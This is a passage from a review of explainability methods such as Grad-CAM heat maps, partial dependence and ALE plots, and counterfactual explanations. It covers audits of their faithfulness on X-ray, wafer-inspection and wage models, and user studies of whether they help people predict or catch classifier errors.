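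$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total value that lies on the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}}$$

A uniform map has $E = 1$, and a map concentrated on the chest has a higher value. The convolutional network's median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both true and false positives.

They then measured how well $E$ separated correct reports from false alarms, and how well the network's own confidence did so. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

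| Hospital | Network's confidence | Concentration on the chest ($E$) | Change from adding $E$ to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

In the Hanoi row, $E$ was informative but made the detector worse, because the detector had been fitted at the NIH. There, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong than others made with the same confidence. The detector therefore treated concentration as a sign of error, although in Hanoi it indicated that a prediction was more likely to be correct. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal comes from a different mix of findings at the two hospitals.

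In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half the network was most confident about reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting reports by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

Chapagai and colleagues argue convincingly that a confident false alarm arises because something in the chest looks like the disease, so the map falls on the chest just as it does for a correct report. These maps had also passed the randomisation test. When the researchers randomised the network's final layer, the rank correlation between the resulting maps and the originals fell to 0.030. A map can therefore depend on the network's weights and still not help to catch its mistakes.

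$E$ is a crude measure, though, because a map may fall on the chest but far from where the disease would be. A finer measure is hard to define for false alarms, since there is no disease in the image to locate.

### Heat maps that led to a shortcut

Heat maps have been more useful for suggesting what a model might be doing wrong. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in a standard set of photographs. On some of the pictures, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a line of text in a corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text.

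Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected from the heat map that the classifier relied on the tag, and they confirmed it by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it called a car a horse after they added the tag. The classifier was an older design, not a convolutional network, so the case shows how to use a heat map but provides no evidence about Grad-CAM.

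The researchers also used a computer to group the heat maps for the whole class, and the maps for pictures with tags formed groups of their own. An auditor who uses such groups is less likely to miss the tag than one who looks at a few maps chosen at random.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained convolutional networks similar to those other researchers had reported as very accurate. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came largely from different sources than those of patients without it, so the networks could use anything typical of a source as a shortcut. Pixel-level heat maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also text markers and the edges of the images.

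DeGrave and colleagues followed this up with three tests. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A generative network trained to turn positive X-rays into negative ones, and negative into positive, changed the text markers, among other things. Swapping the markers between positive and negative X-rays shifted the networks' predictions. The edits were necessary because accuracy can drop at another hospital for many reasons, such as different equipment. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut may work at the new hospital too, in which case accuracy would not fall and testing there would not detect it.

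Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers. They cite 2018 work by Zech and colleagues on a pneumonia network that relied on marks specific to each hospital.

These cases show that a heat map can lead someone to a real fault, despite the poor results with planted shortcuts. But they are successes that researchers chose to publish. Researchers rarely publish cases where a highlighted area turned out to mean nothing, so we can't estimate from the published cases how often a suspicion raised by a heat map is right.

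### A nearly fixed blob on silicon wafers

Chip makers test every chip on a silicon wafer and mark the faulty ones on a *wafer map*, a small picture of the wafer. The pattern of faults, such as a ring at the edge or a scratch, helps engineers find the cause. A 2026 audit, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations for networks that sort these maps into nine classes.

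The audit used 172,950 labelled wafer maps, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and kept wafers from the same production lot together so that near-copies could not appear in both the training and test data. It compared a DenseNet121, a ResNet18 with CBAM attention modules, and two transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny. It applied Grad-CAM to both convolutional networks and to Swin-Tiny, which keeps its features in a grid. For ViT-Tiny, it used *attention rollout*, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. It trained every network three times and scored 198 test wafers per run.

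The two convolutional networks classified best, with an average per-class accuracy of about 90%, but their heat maps were almost unrelated to the defects. The ResNet18 with CBAM produced nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for examples from all nine classes. The blob seemed to vary when laid over the wafers, mainly because the pattern of faults showed through it. The rank correlation between the map and the faulty chips was 0.037. For the DenseNet121, the blobs were mostly in the lower corners and the correlation was 0.015.

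A poor match with the defects could again mean that the networks use something else. The audit therefore computed deletion scores, where a lower value is better, by setting the highest-ranked pixels to zero. It compared each map with a random ranking and with RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture 4,000 times and averages the masks according to the class probability that remains. The table gives the results for one training run of each network:

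| Network and explanation | Deletion score | Random ranking | RISE | Deletion score with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

For the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as chance. The RISE scores show that both networks depend on particular pixels that Grad-CAM did not identify. RISE has an advantage because it builds its maps by setting pixels to zero, as the test does, but this can hardly explain the gap between scores of 0.49 and 0.09.

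The last column shows why the explanations should not be ranked by these numbers. When the audit blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout fell from first place to third and the ResNet18's fixed blob came first. Blurring may leave enough of a small cluster of faults for the network to recognise, so a map that marks the cluster precisely scores low. The audit concludes that a faithfulness score applies to the combination of network, explanation method and way of removing pixels.

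The audit attributes Grad-CAM's poor results to its indirect use of gradients and its coarse scale. The scale may matter most. A standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 reduces each side of an image by a factor of 32, which would leave a last layer of two by two cells for a wafer map 64 pixels wide. The Grad-CAM map is then four numbers, and a bright cell becomes a blob in one corner when the map is enlarged. Such a map can't show a defect in the centre. It could be a correct account of the network's last step and still give an engineer no information about the defect, because each cell's receptive field covers most or all of the wafer and the upper left cell may contribute the most for every pattern.

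A second test in the audit fits this explanation. It used photographs of manufactured objects, 256 pixels wide, for which the grid would have been eight by eight cells. Grad-CAM on the ResNet18 had a deletion score of 0.413 and RISE had 0.886. The finer grid is not the only possible reason, because the networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs and the audit trained each only once. On the same photographs, attention rollout had the best overlap with the outlined defects but the worst deletion score of the four networks' own explanations.

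The audit didn't score the CBAM weights themselves. It shows them for one wafer with a defect in the centre. For that wafer, the Grad-CAM map was almost completely dark, and the weights of two middle modules formed coarse blocks. It is therefore still unclear whether the CBAM weights explain the network better than Grad-CAM does.

### Heat maps offered without a test

According to the audit, in the great majority of published work on industrial inspection, researchers judge heat maps by eye, without checking whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues made a similar complaint about work in pathology.

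In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, Gupta and Monga (2026) added a CBAM module to a convolutional network and trained it on brain scans showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. They also built a web application that shows a Grad-CAM map beside each prediction. The network classified 96.7% of the test scans correctly. The evidence for the maps is that they highlight areas where doctors would expect each kind of tumour, such as near the centre of the base of the brain for pituitary tumours.

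The map is plausible, but a network could recognise pituitary tumours partly from the surrounding anatomy, and its map would fall in the same place. The map has 8 by 8 cells stretched over 299 by 299 pixels, so it could hardly separate the tumour from adjacent tissue. Covering the tumour and running the network again would have tested more directly whether the network relied on it. Gupta and Monga acknowledge that they checked the maps only qualitatively and that the small grid limits the maps' precision. They also didn't train the network without CBAM, so the benefit of the attention module is unknown.

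A few examples can't show how common this practice is. It is not universal, since the studies of Bangla hand signs and crop diseases, also from 2026, did test their maps.

### Partial dependence in a study of wages

Economists have long observed that larger firms pay more. Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, used partial dependence to examine whether size itself contributes to the difference. They trained boosted decision trees to predict hourly wages from about 3.4 million yearly records of Portuguese workers, with features such as age, education, occupation, firm size and revenue per worker. On firms outside the training data, the model explained about 49% of the variation in wages, compared with 42% for the best linear model.

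The study includes partial dependence plots for age, tenure (time with the firm) and firm size. Because age and tenure are correlated, it also includes accumulated local effects (ALE) curves for both, as well as for revenue per worker. A partial dependence plot for tenure would average over impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years at the firm.

Where both partial dependence and ALE curves exist, they broadly agree. Predicted wages dip in the first months of tenure and then rise, and they climb steeply with age before flattening. However, the partial dependence curves for managers keep rising into the fifties, whereas the ALE curve for age levels off after the forties. This difference probably comes from the grouping and not the method, because the ALE curve pools all workers while the partial dependence plots separate them by qualification. The ALE curve therefore doesn't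 show that pay stops growing in mid-career for everyone. The bicycle data are a clearer case of real conflict, because the two curves move in opposite directions on hot days.

The most striking result is that the curve for firm size is flat or falls slightly in every group of workers. Bakirov and colleagues conclude that larger firms pay more because they employ more qualified people and are more productive. An ALE check was most needed for this curve, since they describe size and productivity as highly collinear, but the main text doesn't include one.

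The plotted curve also differs from the usual definition. Bakirov and colleagues define partial dependence as an average over all workers, but then explain that they fix the other features at their median or most common values. The notes under their figures still describe averages. The two procedures can give different results. For the model $x_1 x_2^2$ and the rows (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 3.5, the average of $x_2^2$. If $x_2$ is fixed at its median of 1.5, the slope is 2.25. A curve at fixed values is an ICE curve for one invented worker at one invented firm. If it is flat, size doesn't matter for that combination, but wages could still rise with size for some workers and fall for others. Drawing separate curves by education and qualification reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

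Even a perfect curve would not show that growth has no effect on pay, because the plot holds revenue per worker fixed. If firms become more productive because they grow, holding it fixed removes part of the effect of size, just as holding the feeling temperature fixed removed part of the effect of warming. Bakirov and colleagues acknowledge that their plots describe the model and are not causal.

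They treat the model's accuracy on unseen firms as a reason to trust the curves. This accuracy is a good reason to trust the model on the kinds of firm that exist. But a partial dependence plot also relies on predictions for invented combinations of feature values, and the accuracy check does not cover these because the unseen firms have the same sorts of combinations as the training firms.

### Advice for clinical research

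The primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues, which is not an official guideline, advises clinical researchers against using a partial dependence plot when features are highly correlated or interact strongly, when the dataset is too small to average over, or when they need to know causes. It recommends adding ICE curves, drawing separate plots for groups, or plotting two features together.

The warning about correlation makes sense for clinical research, which usually aims to learn about patients and not just to describe the model.

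In the primer's example, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a random forest on records of 1,189 heart patients. One feature was *ST depression*, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise. In the partial dependence plot, the predicted risk of heart disease climbs steeply once the depression exceeds 2 millimetres and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 millimetres. But the ICE curves for the same feature cross, and some are U-shaped while others move in only one direction, so the average curve describes many patients badly.

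They also drew ICE curves for the maximum heart rate during exercise, which ranged from 71 to 202 beats per minute in the data. Maximum heart rate falls with age, so some of the curves probably show predicted risk for elderly patients at heart rates they could never reach.

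## Studies of what people learn from the explanations

Even an accurate heat map or curve is of little use if the reader draws the wrong conclusion about the model. To find out what readers learn, researchers give people a task and usually compare those who see an explanation with those who don't. The task may be to predict a network's answer for a new picture, decide whether one of its answers is wrong, or choose the more reliable of two networks. Some researchers instead ask participants how much they trust the network, or how well they think they understand it.

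### Why ratings are weak evidence

More trust is an improvement only if the network deserves it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants rightly trusted it less after seeing explanations of its predictions. The paper also describes an experiment in which Lai and Tan highlighted words in reviews that a program had judged to be genuine or fake. The highlighting made people trust the program more, even when the highlighted words were chosen at random.

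Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate how well they understood an explanation method, on a scale where 3 is fair and 4 is good. The average was 3.7 before the task and 3.8 after it, but fell to 3.5 once participants learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without them only if its accuracy was 6.2% higher for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9% higher for a high-risk one such as driving.

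### Predicting the network's answer

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers, half of them correct. One group also saw heat maps of the examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heat map of the picture they were asked about.

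Participants with heat maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, and those without predicted 55.1%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction across 14 pictures. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, so anyone who said "yes" every time would have scored 71%, though participants had no way of knowing how often it did.

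Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's correct answers but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, possibly for the group with maps alone.) Participants expected the network to be right on 67.3% of these pictures, but it was right on only 42.9%.

The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of those named by people who saw maps were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% for people who didn't see maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may distract people from brightness or contrast, which have no location to highlight. A map also doesn't show how much the score would fall if a feature were missing, so they recommend adding a global measure of this. A partial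 dependence curve for an edited property would be one such measure.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 online participants before screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without any explanation. While studying, some participants saw heat maps, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier.

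There were three tasks. One used a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background. Another used two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. The last used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused, with half of its answers wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly in the last round:

| Shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
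|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves and huskies. Its advantage on the leaves was not statistically significant, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did help there. This may be because a coarse patch is enough to show that a classifier uses the snow, while showing that it uses veins and leaf edges takes finer detail. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

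Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the network's evidence is but not what it is, as with the maps of the "big nose" and "pointy nose" classifiers. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike. But that comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

### Spotting the network's mistakes

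A user usually has the network's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this decision, using 950 online participants, 50 for each combination of method and task. They hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a picture with a single prediction and its explanation, and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps of bird pictures, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But this experiment can't show how much of the belief came from the maps, because it had no group without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names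 were hidden.

In the other task, participants saw four maps of the same picture, each for a different class, and had to choose the map for the correct class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4% of the time when it had not, which is about what guessing would give. For the same wrong predictions, they identified the class the network had predicted 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave them some information about which class the network had predicted, but almost none about whether the prediction was correct.

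*HIVE* also covered networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises its questions about these networks. The later paper argues that people are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the questionnaire did not show how strongly each example matched. These objections apply less to the Grad-CAM results, which come from choices with a right answer.

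Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did have a group without explanations. Their 320 lay participants saw a picture with the answer and confidence of a ResNet-34, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or three similar training pictures of the predicted class. A third of the test pictures were ones the network got right, a third were ones it got wrong, and a third were *adversarial*, with small changes designed to make it fail. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

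| Shown with the answer | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar pictures helped more than Grad-CAM, perhaps because people can easily tell that a bird is not a lorikeet when its colours differ from those of three real lorikeets beside it. With dog breeds, people did worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Most participants knew little about dog breeds, and three pictures of an almost identical breed can make a wrong answer look right.

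Nguyen and colleagues also ran the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 76.7%. The groups were tiny, but there is no sign that expertise made the heat maps more useful.

### Over-reliance

Heat maps look better in Nguyen and colleagues' estimate for ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which the network classifies correctly. People who saw only the confidence score decided correctly whether to accept the network's answer 84.8% of the time, and people with heat maps did so up to 88.8% of the time. A rule that accepted every answer above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time.

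Some of this gain may come from people accepting more answers rather than judging them better. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made people more willing to accept the network's answer, although the prominent-object map had the opposite effect. Someone who accepted every answer would be right about 73% of the time on ordinary photographs, which is the network's own accuracy, but only 33% of the time on the mixture in the table. When the network is usually right, agreeing with it more often can therefore raise people's accuracy even if their judgment has not improved. On the adversarial dog pictures, where every answer was wrong, people with an explanation tended to agree with the network more often than people with only the confidence score.

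Doctors may be prone to the same error. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bussone and colleagues in which primary care physicians used a program to diagnose balance disorders. Physicians who got the fuller explanation relied on the program too much, accepting its results even though they knew it could be wrong. The explanations were lists of the inputs associated with each diagnosis, not heat maps.

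The participants in the heat-map experiments were mostly online workers and people with technical training, so the results may not hold for radiologists, who know where a disease should appear and can reject a map that highlights the wrong place. But this knowledge doesn't help when the map looks reasonable and the prediction is wrong. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study, the maps concentrated on the chest for false alarms as well as for correct reports.

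### Heat maps against counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would lead the network to give a different answer. Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) built these explanations from concepts that people can name. For example, the explanation for changing the answer from "goat" to "sheep" might be to add wool and remove the beard and horns. They call this minimal set of changes a *fault-line*. Their full system, *CX-ToM*, also estimates what the user already understands about the network and uses that estimate to choose the next fault-line.

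The study compared these explanations with heat maps and other methods for a VGG-16 network, using groups of 12 non-experts and groups of 5 people experienced in training such networks. Participants studied 25 pictures with the network's answers, and all but one group also saw explanations. They then saw 8 new pictures without answers or explanations and had to predict the network's answers.

Akula and colleagues measured *justified trust*, which they define as the share of pictures the participant correctly expects the network to get right, plus the share the participant correctly expects it to get wrong. Unlike a trust rating, this score rises when participants distrust the network on pictures it gets wrong. However, the definition doesn't quite match the 6.6% they report for random guessing, since guessing "right" or "wrong" at random should succeed about half the time. Their figure would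 fit a task of naming the network's answer from about 15 options, which is closer to how they describe the test.

| Explanation | Justified trust, non-experts | Justified trust, experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| CAM | 24.0% | 37.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| TCAV (importance of concepts) | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| CVE (counterfactual image regions) | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
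| CX-ToM | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Akula and colleagues conclude that attention maps such as CAM and Grad-CAM are not significantly better than no explanation. Each group had 12 people with 8 pictures each, so the non-expert scores correspond to about 28 correct answers out of 96 with Grad-CAM and 21 with no explanation. A real but modest benefit could easily fail to reach significance in groups this small. Some other heat maps did much better. LIME, which covers patches of the picture to see which ones matter, reached 46.1% with non-experts, and layer-wise relevance propagation reached 51.1% with experts.

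Akula and colleagues developed the winning method themselves, and they removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand before showing them to participants. They don't mention doing this for the other methods, so the editing may explain some of the lead. The results for TCAV and CVE, which other groups developed, are better evidence that people learn more from concepts or counterfactuals than from Grad-CAM. This agrees with Colin and colleagues' view that users need to know what the network uses as well as where it is. Akula and colleagues' method still relies partly on heat maps, though, because they used Grad-CAM to find the image regions from which they built their concepts.

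The same study gives another reason to distrust ratings. Participants who had seen CAM, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad predicted the network's answers slightly better than those who had seen no explanation, but they rated their trust in it lower.

Akula and colleagues also asked participants to choose the more reliable of two networks, the older AlexNet and ResNet-50, from pictures that both had classified correctly. The group with Grad-CAM maps correctly chose ResNet-50, but their average confidence was only 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 7.7 for the CX-ToM group. Each group had only four people and one choice between two networks, so a group could easily have been right by chance.

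### How people read partial dependence plots

Controlled studies of how people read partial dependence plots seem scarce. The closest evidence comes from experiments on models of tabular data. In one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (as described by Alqaraawi and colleagues), 1,250 lay participants estimated the output of a simple linear model. They did better when the model had two features instead of eight and its weights were visible. This is little evidence of how well people read partial dependence curves, since a linear model has no bends or interactions for an average to hide.

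People may well misread partial dependence plots, because even guides describe them in conflicting ways. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn clinical researchers that a partial dependence plot shows association, not causation. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) says that the plot gives a "clear and causal interpretation". Both can be right, since the warning is about patients and the survey describes the model's predictions, but someone who reads only the survey could easily miss this distinction.

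A study could test this directly by showing participants a curve of predicted heart risk and asking whether lowering a patient's heart rate would make the patient healthier or only change the prediction. It could also test whether participants overlook interactions, by showing them a flat curve that hides opposite effects and asking whether the feature matters for a given patient. A second group could answer the same questions with ICE curves added. Until someone runs such a study, the common advice to add ICE curves is based on the information they contain, without evidence that readers understand it.

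### Helpful maps and faithful maps

A user study measures whether a map helps people, not whether it is faithful to the model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, some people saw maps of the prominent object in each image, which couldn't have been faithful because the program that drew them had no access to the classifier. These people judged the network's ImageNet answers about as well as people who saw Grad-CAM maps. On ordinary photographs, both groups did better than people who saw only the confidence score. Perhaps any map that draws attention to the main object makes it easier to check the label.

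A faithful map can also fail to help people understand the network. The fox experiment used a ResNet50, a design for which Grad-CAM is accurate at the last convolutional layer, where people usually apply it. Yet participants who studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's answers no better than those who saw no maps. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of a network's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but impossible for anyone to understand.

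They also compared usefulness with deletion scores and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. On the wolf and leaf images, some of the methods with the best deletion scores helped people least. Deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so this doesn't mean that faithfulness makes maps less useful. Agreement with the object's outline predicted usefulness no better. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between outline agreement scores and people's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

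How much a successful user study implies about faithfulness depends on the task. A person can spot an error from any sign that the answer is wrong, even one unrelated to how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well on such a test. It would be little help in predicting the model's answers for new inputs without highlights, because participants would need to know something about the model's rule. In Colin and colleagues' version of this prediction test, the maps that did not depend on the classifier gave no significant benefit on any of the three tasks.
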